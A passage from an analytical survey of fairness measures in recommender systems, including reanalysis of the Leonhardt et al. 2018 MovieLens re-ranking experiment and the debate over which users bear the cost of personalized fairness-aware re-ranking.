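Do and colleagues use the generalized Lorenz curve, a tool from welfare economics that makes levelling down visible. They sort users from worst off to best off by utility, here the total predicted score of each user's list, and then add up the utilities one user at a time. With sorted utilities u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the height of the curve at the ith user is Uᵢ = u₁ + … + uᵢ.

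| | Worst-off user | Worst-off two | Worst-off three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 9.8 | 19.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |
| Concentrated plan | 9.3 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Split plan | 9.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 38.5 |
| Levelled lists | 9.3 | 18.6 | 27.9 | 37.2 |

The ordinary Lorenz curve divides all these sums by the total, and the Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice the area under it. That division removes the information about how well off people are. The original and levelled lists both produce a straight ordinary curve, but the generalized curve for the levelled lists ends two points lower. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) credit the economist Anthony Shorrocks with extending the Lorenz comparison in 1983 to cases where both the total and its distribution change.

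One set of lists dominates another if its generalized curve is never lower and is higher somewhere. The concentrated plan dominates both the split plan and the levelled lists, so anyone who values gains to users, and values them more when the user is worse off, should choose it, however much extra weight they give to the worst off. Do and colleagues call lists unfair if another possible set would do better in this sense for users without doing worse for items, or better for items without doing worse for users. They also built a re-ranking method on this idea.

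The curve can't always rank two plans. If one plan gives two users 9.0 and 9.8, and another gives them 9.2 and 9.4, the first has the higher total, but the worst-off user does better under the second. The curves cross, and someone has to decide how much the worst-off user's gain is worth. The curve also shows only that someone is worst off and by how much, not who it is, so it doesn't show that User 4 would do better under the split plan. And because it uses raw totals, a user who is happy but rates everything harshly may appear badly off.

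The Gini coefficient is less of a problem for items than for users. Because the number of slots is fixed, reducing one item's exposure always gives more to another. Users' total utility can fall, so their utilities may be equal only because everyone has less. Do and colleagues prove that in services that recommend people to each other, such as dating sites, there are cases with five or more users where pushing for equal utility eventually leaves everyone with none. In an experiment with about 13,000 Twitter users, a method that penalised unequal utility could not help the worst-off users further once it was close to strict equality, and only lowered the utility of better-off users.

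### Gaps between groups

Companies and regulators often compare groups, for example by checking whether men and women get equally good recommendations. A group average can hide differences within the group. Under the split plan, if users 1 and 2 form one group and users 3 and 4 another, the average list overlap is 0.75 in both, so the gap between the groups is zero, even though one user in each group lost an item and the other lost nothing.

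To see how much this matters with real data, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, applied the same measures to groups and to individuals. They had language models recommend ten items to each user and checked the lists against choices they had hidden from the models. The groups combined three attributes, such as gender, age and whether the user was in work. This table gives the results for one of the models, GLM-4-9B, with Gini coefficients of nDCG, the accuracy measure that favours hits near the top of a list:

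| Data | Users with at least one hit | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 37.7% | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| LFM-1B (music) | 65.8% | 0.162 | 0.462 |
| JobRec (job titles) | 5.4% | 0.828 | 0.956 |

For films and music, the model's results appeared fairly even between groups but very uneven between individuals, with most of the inequality lying within groups. Dividing users by more attributes widened the gaps between groups, but individuals still differed more than groups did in every case. Neither kind of measure could replace the other, because no measure of inequality between individuals consistently ranked the models in the same order as any measure of inequality between groups.

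The Gini coefficient is at least as large as the share of users who score zero. In the MovieLens test, 62.3% of users had no hits, so the coefficient had to be at least 0.623, and differences among the other users added only 0.08. Many of those zeros may be due more to the test than to the recommendations, because the test counts unrated films as misses. Researchers therefore have to choose between predicted scores, which exist for every item but may be wrong, and hidden ratings, which are real opinions but cover very few items.

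### Standard deviation and the worst-off user

The standard deviation of accuracy across users is a common alternative to the Gini coefficient. It measures the typical distance from the average but, unlike the Gini coefficient, does not divide by the average, so the two measures can disagree. With one of the music models in the 2025 study, adding users' personal attributes to the prompt lowered average nDCG from 0.310 to 0.208. The standard deviation between groups barely changed, from 0.179 to 0.178, but the Gini coefficient rose from 0.285 to 0.358 because similar gaps were larger relative to the lower average.

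Another option is to look only at the worst-off user. This works reasonably well with predicted scores. In the example, the worst-off user has 9.3 under the concentrated plan and 9.2 under the split plan. It works badly with hidden ratings, where the minimum is usually zero because at least one user has no hits. Rampisela and colleagues found that in the job data even the average of the worst-off quarter of groups was zero for every model they tried.

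The minimum also depends only on the worst-off user. It is 9.3 for both the levelled lists and the concentrated plan, so they tie on this measure. One way to break the tie is to compare the second-worst-off users, then the third, and so on. The second-worst-off user scores 9.8 under the concentrated plan and 9.3 under the levelled lists, so the concentrated plan ranks higher.

### Differences between similar users

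The measures so far treat any difference between users as equally suspect. But a system may serve someone badly because they have rated only a few films, or because few films suit their tastes, and this is not obviously unfair. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, start from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), gives more weight to a gap when the two users are alike:

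PUF = average over all pairs of users of sim(u, v) × |S(u) − S(v)|

S(u) is the quality of user u's list on a scale from 0 to 1, and sim(u, v) is the similarity of the histories of users u and v on the same scale. One way to calculate similarity is to divide the number of items both users have used by the number that at least one of them has used. The average should count each pair of users once, but the formula in the paper counts each pair twice, so PUF could exceed 1.

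In the four-user example, suppose users 1 to 3 have identical histories (similarity 1) and user 4 has a similarity of 0.2 with each of them. If S is the satisfaction ratio, PUF is 0.005 for the concentrated plan and 0.023 for the split plan. The split plan scores much worse because user 1 gets a poorer list than users 2 and 3, who have the same history.

This result also points to a weakness in PUF. A user unlike everyone else has a low similarity in every pair, so a platform could concentrate the losses on that person and barely change PUF, even though people with unusual tastes may need protection most.

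UF, an older measure, is based on whether similar users get similar items, regardless of whether the users like those items. It is a poor fit for re-ranking that aims at coverage, because such re-ranking often has to give different items to users with similar tastes. PUF doesn't penalise this as long as those users are equally happy with their items.

To test the measures, Rampisela and colleagues gave every user in four data sets as many relevant items as possible. At each step, they then replaced the lists of another 10% of users with irrelevant items. They expected unfairness to peak when half the users had bad lists. PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern, but the Gini coefficient kept rising as more users got bad lists. They regard this as a fault because the coefficient reflected the fall in quality more than the differences between users.

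That judgement is open to question. In a simplified version of the test, a share z of users have lists of quality 0 and the rest have lists of quality 1. The Gini coefficient is then z, and the standard deviation is √(z(1 − z)). The Gini coefficient is 0.1 if 10% of users have bad lists and 0.9 if 90% do, but the standard deviation is 0.3 in both cases. The two cases are therefore equally unfair by the standard deviation, but many people would call the second worse, which agrees with the Gini coefficient.

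Both PUF and the standard deviation allow levelling down, in which a recommender counts as fair because it serves everyone badly. In the tests with real recommenders on QK-video, a data set of videos that people had shared, item-based nearest neighbours had an nDCG of 0.009, compared with 0.038 for the best model, yet it was the fairest by both measures. Its standard deviation was 0.054, less than half the best model's 0.119, because its lists were useless to nearly everyone.

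### Fairness as a varied list for everyone

Another view is that the original top-N list is unfair if it is too narrow. Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, is concerned with filter bubbles, in which a system learns what a person likes and shows them less and less of anything else. On this view, fairness means guaranteeing each user a minimum of individual diversity.

Logé measures how different two items are by the distance between the rows of numbers that matrix factorization assigns to them. The diversity of a list of N items is the sum of the distances between its items, divided by the largest such sum for any N items in the catalogue. A system satisfies "individual α-diversity" if every user's list scores at least α. If only the average had to reach α, very varied lists for some users could make up for narrow lists for others.

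The proposed re-ranking method works on one user at a time:

1. Remove the item that is closest to the rest of the list.
2. Among the items outside the list with a predicted score above a floor, add the one that is furthest from the rest.
3. If this brings back the item just removed, lower the floor.
4. Repeat until the list reaches α.

The floor starts at the lowest predicted score in the original list. Unless scores tie, no item outside a top-N list scores that high, so the first round puts the removed item back. Swaps begin only after the floor drops, so the user gives up some predicted score for the added variety.

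For someone who has only ever watched westerns, the best list by the satisfaction ratio is probably all westerns. Leonhardt and colleagues would count a more varied list as a loss to this user, while Logé would count it as fair treatment. Logé asks whether it is fair to withhold variety from people who have never signalled that they want it, since a person inside a filter bubble has had little chance to do so. But some people simply prefer westerns, and the same α applies to them. Logé had not yet tested the method or worked out how high α should be.

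Individual α-diversity also says nothing about coverage, since every user could get the same varied list.

### Judging fairness and relevance together

A platform comparing several re-ranking methods has to weigh fairness against the quality of the lists. Averaging the two scores can give too much weight to the one with the wider range. If accuracy varies between 0.004 and 0.13 and evenness of exposure between 0.4 and 1, evenness will mostly determine the average.

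Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, propose measuring how far a system is from the best trade-off between relevance and item fairness that the data allow. They first fill users' lists with as many items as possible that the users' hidden ratings show they like. Then they replace the most-shown items one at a time with items that few or no lists contain. Each step gives a relevance score and an item fairness score, and these pairs trace a frontier. A system's joint score is its distance from a chosen point on the frontier, such as the middle.

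In one of the study's illustrations, three models have averages of 0.55, 0.425 and 0.5, so the first looks best. Their distances from the middle of the frontier are 0.582, 0.578 and 0.376, so the third is closest to a balanced trade-off. The study also compared 16 combinations of recommender and re-ranking method on each of six data sets. The average and the distance gave different winners in 29% of cases, and in 44% when the relevance measure accounted for list order.

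Coverage is one measure of item fairness, but it was not suitable for every data set. In some data sets, the most relevant lists already included every item, so there was no trade-off between relevance and coverage to measure. Measures of how evenly items share exposure, such as entropy and the Gini coefficient, worked better.

This method can't detect unfairness between users, because its relevance score is an average over all of them.

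## The measured cost of re-ranking to individual users

The most direct evidence of what individual users lose when lists are re-ranked for coverage comes from a two-page 2018 paper in which Leonhardt and colleagues applied their two disparity measures to MovieLens lists. A table in the survey by Zhao and colleagues adds a comparison between men and women.

### The 2018 experiment

Leonhardt and colleagues used MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films. They predicted the missing ratings with a nearest-neighbour method and with non-negative matrix factorization. Each user's list had five films, making 4,715 slots in total.

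They re-ranked the lists with two methods:

- Random takes a user's ℓ highest-scoring films and draws five of them, giving each the same chance. They set ℓ to 10, 50, 100 and 500.
- Greedy is the 2014 heuristic, which swaps in new films above a minimum predicted score. Its setting θ is the intended increase in coverage, and they set it to 10, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. They do not report the minimum score.

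In their plots, both disparities rise as coverage rises. They give exact figures for only one combination, Greedy with nearest-neighbour predictions:

| | Start of the reported increase | End of the reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.6% | 60.5% |
| Score Disparity | 0.01% | 3.6% |
| Recommendation Disparity | 0.2% | 20.1% |

The starting figures must come from Greedy's lowest setting, θ = 10, because both disparities would be exactly zero before re-ranking. The coverage figures fit this reading. Coverage rises from 1.6% of the 1,682 films (27) to 60.5% (about 1,017), an increase of 990, and θ also rises by 990, from 10 to 1,000. Each unit of θ therefore seems to add one film, so the original lists must have contained only 17 different films.

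That is a very small number for 943 people. Adomavicius and Kwon tested a user-based nearest-neighbour method that recommended 190 films, but they used only users and films with long rating histories. MovieLens 100K includes films that hardly anyone has rated, and these can have the highest averages. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (Cissé and Mouhoub, 2026) ranked the MovieLens films by average rating, and its results imply that the top five had at most ten ratings of 4 or 5 in total.

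A nearest-neighbour method with no minimum number of ratings could predict a 5 for almost everyone because one or two viewers rated a film highly. Leonhardt and colleagues do not list the 17 films, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, many of the "favourites" that Greedy removed had very few ratings, and users lost less than the measurements suggest.

### The size of the disparities

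Doubling a Gini coefficient gives the average gap between two random users as a share of the mean. A Score Disparity of 0.036 therefore means that two random users' satisfaction ratios differ on average by 7.2% of the mean ratio, and a Recommendation Disparity of 0.201 means that their list overlaps differ on average by 40.2% of the mean overlap. If users keep an average of about four of their five original films, the average gap in overlap is about 1.6 films.

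Even before any re-ranking, differences in accuracy between users are usually much larger than 0.036. When Rampisela and colleagues tested seven ordinary recommenders on two larger MovieLens data sets, the Gini coefficient of nDCG across users was roughly 0.7 for all of them. The comparison is loose because satisfaction ratios have a much narrower range than nDCG.

### How many users bore the loss

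An average difference of 7.2% could come from small differences between most users or large differences between a few. Leonhardt and colleagues do not report how many users lost films, but their figures allow an estimate. The calculations below are not in their paper.

The result at θ = 10 supports the assumption that Greedy makes one replacement for each film it adds. When very few slots change, Recommendation Disparity is almost equal to the share of slots changed, regardless of which users are affected. Ten replacements in 4,715 slots would be 0.21%, and the reported disparity is 0.2%.

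At θ = 1,000, Greedy would then have changed 21.2% of the slots, leaving a mean overlap of 0.788. The Gini coefficient of values between 0 and 1 can be at most 1 minus their mean, which is 0.212 here. It reaches that maximum when some users keep their whole list and the rest keep none of it. The reported Gini coefficient of 0.201 is about 95% of the maximum.

The same 1,000 replacements would produce very different disparities depending on who received them:

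| How the 1,000 replacements fall | Users affected | Recommendation Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| One per user, with a second for 57 users | 943 | 0.014 |
| At random over all slots | about 660 | 0.124 |
| Two per affected user | 500 | 0.126 |
| Three per affected user | about 333 | 0.174 |
| Four per affected user | 250 | 0.198 |
| Five per affected user | 200 | 0.212 |

The reported value lies between the last two rows. The simplest explanation is that between 200 and 250 users, about a fifth to a quarter, lost all or nearly all of their original films, while the others lost nothing. Other distributions would also give a disparity of 0.201, such as 155 users losing all five films and 225 losing one, but even then a sixth of the users would receive more than three quarters of the replacements. Scattering the replacements randomly across users would give a disparity of only 0.124, so chance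 alone is unlikely to explain the result.

The Score Disparity gives a rough estimate of these users' losses. If 200 to 250 users received all the replacements, a value of 0.036 implies that their lists' total predicted scores fell by about a fifth. If their original films scored close to 5, each replacement scored about one point less than the film it displaced. At θ = 10, the same reasoning gives a loss of only about 0.1 to 0.4 points per replacement. Greedy apparently ran out of swaps with small losses and then made swaps with larger ones.

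At least two things could explain why Greedy concentrated the loss. The program may have gone through the users in a fixed order, filling one person's list with new films before moving to the next. If so, a small change to the program could spread the loss. Or some users may have had far more acceptable new films than others, perhaps because they rate generously or because the system had more data on them. Spreading the loss would then mean giving other users films with lower predicted scores.

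The loss could be spread almost evenly, as in the first row of the table, where nearly every user would give up one film and coverage would still reach 1,017 films. If each replacement again meant a loss of about one point, Score Disparity would be about 0.2% instead of 3.6%. Muter and Aytekin describe a similar arrangement, in which each item goes to a different user and the same few items fill all the remaining slots. They object because exposure remains very uneven across items, but the arrangement treats users almost equally.

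The even plan works only if each user can be given a different suitable new film. Leonhardt and colleagues do not report how many films met the minimum score for each user, so it is unclear whether Greedy could have achieved this on their data. The even plan might also cause a larger total loss across users, since it could not give every new film to the user who would like it most.

Envy is another measure of the outcome. Rampisela and colleagues describe it as the extra utility a user would get from someone else's list. The original lists drew on the same 17 films, so they must have been very similar. A user who lost all five films would therefore probably prefer almost any unaffected user's list, at least according to the predicted scores.

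### Disparity from a fair lottery

Random gives every user the same chance of keeping each original film, but some users are luckier than others. With ℓ = 10, it draws five films from a pool that contains the user's five originals and five others. The chance of keeping exactly k originals is the number of ways to choose k of the five originals and 5 − k of the five others, divided by the 252 ways to choose five films from ten:

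| Original films kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/252 | 25/252 | 100/252 | 100/252 | 25/252 | 1/252 |

Under Random, users keep an average of 2.5 films, and the average difference between two users picked at random is 0.886 films. Dividing 0.886 by twice the mean gives a Recommendation Disparity of 0.177. This is close to Greedy's 0.201, although Random does not favour any user.

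The same calculation for the other settings gives these values:

| Films in the pool (ℓ) | Average number of originals kept | Users who keep none | Expected Recommendation Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 58% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 77% | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.95 |

These values depend only on the length of the list and the size of the pool, so Random would produce about the same rise on any data set with any prediction model. A larger pool also brings more films into the lists, so coverage and disparity rise together. With ℓ = 500, nearly everyone loses all five original films. The disparity is close to 1 because the few users who keep one account for almost all of the remaining overlap, not because most users did well at the expense of a minority.

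Differences due to luck also even out over time. If a platform drew new lists every week from the same pools of ten, the disparity in the total number of original films each user received over a year would be about 0.026. Greedy, however, might choose the same users every week if the predictions and the order of processing stayed the same. We can't tell these cases apart from the disparity in one set of lists, so a fair test would have to add up each user's losses over many rounds.

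Users with equal chances of keeping a film can still have different expected losses in predicted score. Someone whose tenth-best film scores almost as high as their best loses little from the draw, while someone with only five good options may lose a lot. Score Disparity under Random therefore reflects both luck and differences between users. To separate them, researchers could repeat the draw many times and compare users' average satisfaction ratios.

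### A comparison between men and women

Zhao and colleagues trained a matrix-factorization model on MovieLens 1M and then tried to improve one property at a time, adding a penalty during training to improve fairness and re-ranking the finished lists to improve diversity. Their user fairness score compares the quality of recommendations for men and women, and their item fairness score compares the most popular 20% of films with the rest. Higher values are better on every measure, and each figure is an average of three runs.

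| Version | Utility | User fairness (gender) | Item fairness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.298 | 0.856 | 0.029 | 0.730 |
| Trained for user fairness | 0.255 | 0.953 | 0.029 | 0.711 |
| Trained for item fairness | 0.257 | 0.810 | 0.094 | 0.781 |
| Re-ranked for individual diversity | 0.272 | 0.857 | 0.058 | 0.793 |
| Re-ranked for coverage | 0.296 | 0.832 | 0.032 | 0.955 |

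Re-ranking for coverage brought 95.5% of the films into the lists and lowered utility by less than 1%. Fairness between men and women fell from 0.856 to 0.832. Zhao and colleagues explain that the method had to adjust only a few recommendations. A rough calculation supports this. MovieLens 1M has about 3,700 rated films, and coverage rose by about 830 of them. Even with five films per list, 6,040 users have 30,200 slots, so the method needed to change fewer than 3% of them. Greedy had to change about 21% of the slots in the 2018 experiment.

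The difference comes mainly from initial coverage, which was 73% in the survey and about 1% in the 2018 study. If the survey's method made one replacement per new film, Recommendation Disparity could not have exceeded about 0.03, even if a few users had their whole lists replaced. Re-ranking for coverage therefore poses much less risk to a platform that already shows most of its catalogue than to one that shows everyone the same 17 films.

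A small average loss can still fall on one group. Zhao and colleagues describe their fairness score as a ratio between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. If this is the worse-served group's utility divided by the better-served group's, and if women are 28% of the users, as Cissé and Mouhoub report for MovieLens 1M, each group's utility can be estimated. The survey does not state which gender the model served worse, but by these estimates only that group lost utility in either case. If it was women, re-ranking for coverage lowered their utility from 0.266 to 0.258 and left men's at 0.311. If it was men, theirs fell from 0.285 to 0.280, while women's rose from 0.332 to 0.337.

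This estimate is based on small differences. The survey does not report how much the results varied across the three runs, so some or all of a 0.024 change in the fairness score could be noise.

Re-ranking for individual diversity had almost the opposite effect. Utility fell by 9%, but the gender ratio stayed at 0.857, so men and women lost about the same proportion. Coverage rose only to 0.793, but item fairness doubled, from 0.029 to 0.058. Re-ranking for coverage barely changed item fairness, probably because most of the films it added appeared only a few times.

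The ratio is a poor guide on its own. The version trained for user fairness has the best ratio in the table, 0.953, but its utility fell by 14%. On the same assumptions as before, both men and women got worse recommendations than under the original model, and the gap narrowed because the better-served group lost more, an effect known as levelling down. The worse-served group also did worse than after re-ranking for coverage (0.246 against 0.258 if that group was women, and 0.252 against 0.280 if it was men).

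### Why group and individual results can differ

The 2018 study and the survey used different data, models and re-ranking methods, so their results can't be compared directly. The survey's score also includes any gap between men and women that existed before re-ranking, while the 2018 disparities reflect only the effect of re-ranking.

Comparing group averages can hide losses that fall on a minority of individuals. MovieLens 100K has 273 women and 670 men. Suppose Greedy replaced the entire lists of 58 women and 142 men, about 21% of each group. Average overlap with the original lists would be 0.79 in both groups, so the gender gap would be close to zero. Recommendation Disparity between individuals would be 0.212, the highest possible value for that number of replacements.

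Conversely, disparity between individuals can be low even when all of the loss falls on one gender. If every woman lost one film and no man lost any, the average overlap would be 0.8 for women and 1 for men, but disparity between individuals would be only 0.044, less than a quarter of the reported value. Many people would find this outcome more troubling than an uneven loss unrelated to gender. The individual measure can't show the difference because it doesn't take gender into account.

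Leonhardt and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a shop that tries out unproven goods on poor customers, but their experiment did not divide users by income, gender or any other characteristic. It showed that re-ranking affected some users more than others, but not that it disadvantaged a particular class of people, as the word "discrimination" in their paper might suggest.

Group and individual measures of fairness sometimes lead to the same choice of system. Rampisela and colleagues tested language models as recommenders, and on all three data sets the model and prompt with the lowest Gini coefficient between groups also had the lowest between individuals, although the rest of the ranking often differed. A platform can't count on the two measures agreeing, yet most research on fairness in recommender systems considers only groups, according to Rampisela.

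### Later citations and the lack of replications

Later authors have cited the 2018 result more broadly than one small experiment supports. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) cites it as support for the claim that algorithms that improve diversity can lead to discrimination among users. Cissé and Mouhoub cite it as empirical evidence of a direct trade-off between diversity and user fairness, and conclude that a system has to balance the two.

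The cautious claim that such algorithms *can* treat users unequally is well supported, but the stronger claim is not. Greedy concentrated its losses on far fewer users than it needed to for the same rise in coverage, unless most users had no suitable new films, and much of Random's disparity would arise in any lottery. The figures show what these two methods did on one data set. They do not establish whether another method could have reached the same coverage with less disparity.

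Cissé and Mouhoub's own experiments do not test the claim either. Their method combines everyone's preferences into a single list of 5, 10 or 20 films, so the length of the list fixes the number of different films recommended. They measure the variety within that list and its fairness between groups, using the gap between men's and women's average ratings of it. On MovieLens 100K with 20 films, their method did better than three standard voting rules on both measures. But variety within a list is individual diversity, so the result does not directly show what happens when a platform tries to spread its catalogue over many lists.

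Neither of these papers repeats the 2018 experiment, and no replication seems to have been published. The closest studies examine related questions about groups of users. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* compared five methods for reducing popularity bias by how closely the popularity of the recommended films matched users' past choices. One method did better for fans of blockbusters and another for fans of niche films. *Who Pays?* (2022) also examines whether fairness to providers affects some users more than others. Zhao and colleagues call for extensive experiments to find out whether fairness and diversity inherently conflict or a system can improve both.

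The 2018 study would be easy to replicate because the ratings are public and the lists are short. The most useful result would be a count of users by how many of their five films they lost, from none to all five, which would show how concentrated the loss was. Running Greedy several times, with the users in a different order each time, would show whether the same users lose films in every run. If they do, their predicted scores are a more likely cause than the order in which the program processed them.

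## Which users lose and which gain

A re-ranking method that selects the smallest losses will tend to choose the same users, whatever order the program puts them in, because the smallest losses come from users whose scores fall slowly from one item to the next.

### Why flat preferences attract unusual items

Suppose a platform wants to place four obscure films. Eva's scores are nearly flat, so she would lose 0.2 points on the first film and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on the next three. Finn has clear favourites and would lose 1.0 on each film. A method that minimizes the total loss gives all four films to Eva, because Finn would lose twice as much as she does on even the last one. The total loss is 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 if each took two films. Eva loses little on each film, but she bears the whole loss, which is more than Finn would lose by taking one film.

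Eva's scores may be flat because she enjoys many kinds of film, because she rates everything about the same, or because the system knows too little about her to tell which films she would prefer. The method treats all three cases alike.

Broad tastes don't always produce flat scores. Someone who loves only one film from each of ten studios has a broad history but may care a great deal about which film they get.

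### Personalized fairness-aware re-ranking

Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, made users' breadth of taste part of the re-ranking rule. They wanted each list to include more providers, such as sellers or studios, while changing less for users with narrow tastes. Their method builds a list one item at a time, always adding the item v with the highest value of:

P(v|u) + λ × τ(u) × (sum of P(d|u) over the providers d of item v that are not yet in the list)

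P(v|u) is the predicted likelihood that user u will like the item, and λ sets how strongly the platform favours providers not yet in the list. P(d|u) is each provider's weight, which is equal for all providers by default. Once a provider has an item in the list, its other items get no bonus.

The tolerance weight τ(u) is the entropy of the user's history:

τ(u) = −Σ I(d|u) log I(d|u)

Here I(d|u) is provider d's share of the user's ratings, with higher ratings counting for more. The weight is zero for a user who has rated items from only one provider, and it rises as their ratings spread over more providers.

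One of Liu and Burke's data sets came from Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to low-income entrepreneurs. They treated its eight world regions as the providers. With natural logarithms, a lender whose history is split equally among four regions has a tolerance of 1.39, while one with 94% in Africa and 2% in each of three other regions has a tolerance of 0.29. If λ is 0.5 and each region's weight is 1/8, a loan from a new region gets a bonus of 0.087 for the first lender and 0.018 for the second. If that loan has a predicted likelihood of 0.55 and the best loan from a region already in the list has 0.60, the bonus is large enough to put the new region's loan ahead only for the first lender. A lender who has lent only in Africa gets no bonus, so that lender's list stays the same however high λ is.

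Liu and Burke compared this method with a version that sets τ to 1 for everyone. The table gives the average share of providers in a user's list when re-ranking has lowered nDCG by 5%. The predictions come from a matrix-factorization model.

| Data | Original lists | Same weight for everyone | Personalized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust (film ratings) | 44.6% | 69.2% | 64.6% |
| MovieLens 1M | 44.4% | 72.1% | 70.5% |

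Personalization made the trade-off worse on both sets of films. This may be weak evidence about real tastes, because the data didn't include providers. Liu and Burke invented ten providers and assigned each film to one at random, so a user's tolerance couldn't reflect any liking for a provider's work. It would partly reflect how many films the user had rated, since someone with two ratings can have rated films from at most two providers. New users therefore appear to have narrow tastes, and the method changes their lists less.

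On Kiva, where the regions are real, the share rose from 34.1% to 69.2% with one version and 69.8% with the other. The paper gives both results the same label, so it is unclear which version did better.

These figures measure variety within each list, not coverage of the catalogue, and they are averages over users. Liu and Burke do not report how the accuracy loss was divided between broad and narrow users.

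### The objection that flexible users pay for everyone

Burke later joined Farastu and Mattei in questioning who bears the cost of this approach. *Who Pays?* defines the cost of fairness to user j as:

δ(j) = U(j, original list) − U(j, re-ranked list)

U is the list's utility to the user. The argument assumes that δ(j) is never negative and that the platform's goals for providers fix the total loss in utility across all users. Any loss that users with narrow tastes avoid then falls on users with broad tastes.

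It also gives users a reason to hide their tastes. In the theory of allocation, a rule allows bossiness if someone can change what others receive by reporting false preferences, without changing what they receive themselves. This rarely applies to recommendations, because a false profile usually makes a user's own list worse. Farastu, Mattei and Burke therefore propose a relaxed notion, ε-bossiness, which covers users who accept a small loss from a false profile to avoid a larger one from re-ranking. The signs in their formula are inconsistent, but the idea amounts to:

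ε = (loss from re-ranking with an honest profile) − (loss from using a false profile)

The strategy benefits the user if ε is positive. Suppose re-ranking lowers the value of recommendations to a Kiva lender with broad interests by 0.5 points. If she lends only in Africa for a while, her tolerance falls to zero and her list is exempt from re-ranking, but the system then has less information about her, which lowers the value of her recommendations by 0.2 points. Her net gain is 0.3 points. If the total loss from re-ranking is fixed, other users together lose an extra 0.5 points.

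*Who Pays?* is a position paper and does not test how often people would do this. A user would have to know roughly how the rule works, and on Kiva pretending would involve lending real money. Pretending would be easier on a site that learns from clicks, and *Who Pays?* notes that people may already choose what to click to avoid related advertising. But users with broad tastes can bear most of the loss even if everybody is honest.

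### Whether the total cost is fixed

Assuming a fixed total conflicts with the reason for personalizing. Giving unusual items to the people who mind them least should lower the total, as it did for Eva and Finn.

Sonboli, Eskandanian and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Multi-aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-ranking*, provide some evidence for this. They gave each user a separate tolerance for variety in each item feature. For example, a lender who always supports women in Kenya but has no favourite type of business could be shown loans from unusual sectors but not from other countries. These tolerances varied widely among Kiva users, some of whom had lent to only one country.

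Sonboli and colleagues then promoted "protected" items, such as loans from countries that rarely appear on Kiva, both with and without the personal tolerance weights. The table shows the share of recommendation slots these items received at two levels of accuracy loss.

| Data and method | 1% loss of nDCG | 3% loss of nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Kiva, without tolerance weights | 14.0% | 17.0% |
| Kiva, with tolerance weights | 16.8% | 22.8% |
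| Films, without tolerance weights | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| Films, with tolerance weights | 36.6% | 41.3% |

On the film data, the personalized version achieved more exposure at a 1% loss than the other version did at 3%. The total loss for a given amount of exposure therefore depends on whose lists change. If a user with flexible tastes pretends to have narrow ones and the platform still requires the same exposure, the loss shifts to users who mind the changes more, and the total rises.

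*Who Pays?* partly anticipates this problem, arguing that providers lose if other users do not take on the loss that a bossy user avoids. This would happen under Liu and Burke's rule with λ held constant. The rule re-ranks each list separately, so one lender's false profile would leave everyone else's list unchanged, and new regions would appear less often. Other users would lose only if the platform then raised λ to compensate. By contrast, a method with a fixed coverage target would have to place the item in another list immediately.

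Farastu, Mattei and Burke weigh several remedies:

- **Stop personalizing the fairness rule.** This may not remove the problem, because the model that predicts users' scores may already have learned who likes promoted items.
- **Require a minimum number of promoted items in every list.** Everyone then contributes, including people whose tastes really are narrow. Users may notice that one slot always holds something less relevant and learn to ignore it.
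- **Limit how much any one user can lose.** A bossy user can still avoid some cost, but can shift only so much of it to others. The methods they cite calculate all the lists together, whereas a working platform has to produce lists as people arrive.

### Ordinary lists and niche tastes

*Who Pays?* defines cost by assuming that the original list is the best a user could have. This excludes the possibility that re-ranking improves a user's list, which could happen if the original recommendations suit some users poorly.

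Abdollahpouri and colleagues looked for such users in MovieLens 1M in 2019. They called a film popular if it was in the top 20% by popularity, and divided the 6,040 users by the share of popular films in their histories:

- **Niche users** were the 20% with the lowest share. More than half of the films they had rated were outside the popular group.
- **Blockbuster-focused users** were the 20% with the highest share, on average more than 85%.
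- **Diverse users** were everyone in between.

Each algorithm trained on 80% of the ratings and recommended ten films to each user. Two nearest-neighbour methods and two kinds of matrix factorization gave all three groups a higher share of popular films than their histories contained. The gap was widest for niche users. SVD++, one of the matrix-factorization methods, came closest to matching users' histories.

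The study also measured how far the average popularity of a group's recommendations exceeded that of its history:

ΔGAP = (average popularity in recommendations − average popularity in histories) / average popularity in histories

A film's popularity is the share of users who have rated it. Niche users again had the largest increase, partly because ΔGAP is relative to the average popularity of the films in a group's histories, which is lowest for niche users. If every user gets the same list of films with an average popularity of 40%, ΔGAP is 3 for a group whose histories average 10% and only 0.6 for a group whose histories average 25%.

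*User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* repeated the comparison with three groups of equal size. A fifth of all ratings went to 111 films, less than 3% of the catalogue. An item-based nearest-neighbour method filled every recommendation slot with these films, even for niche users. Two matrix-factorization methods filled 64% and 74% of slots with them.

A recommendation that doesn't match the popularity of the films a user usually watches isn't necessarily bad. Abdollahpouri and colleagues did not measure accuracy for each group. They found that niche users had rated the most films, and they suggest that heavy users run out of popular films and move on to obscure ones. A long history full of obscure films therefore doesn't prove that a user dislikes hits, though the user may have already decided to skip the hits they haven't rated.

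*Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet, 2023) found that the mismatch also correlated significantly with users' interest in different genres and with how varied the popularity of their past choices was.

### Active and inactive users

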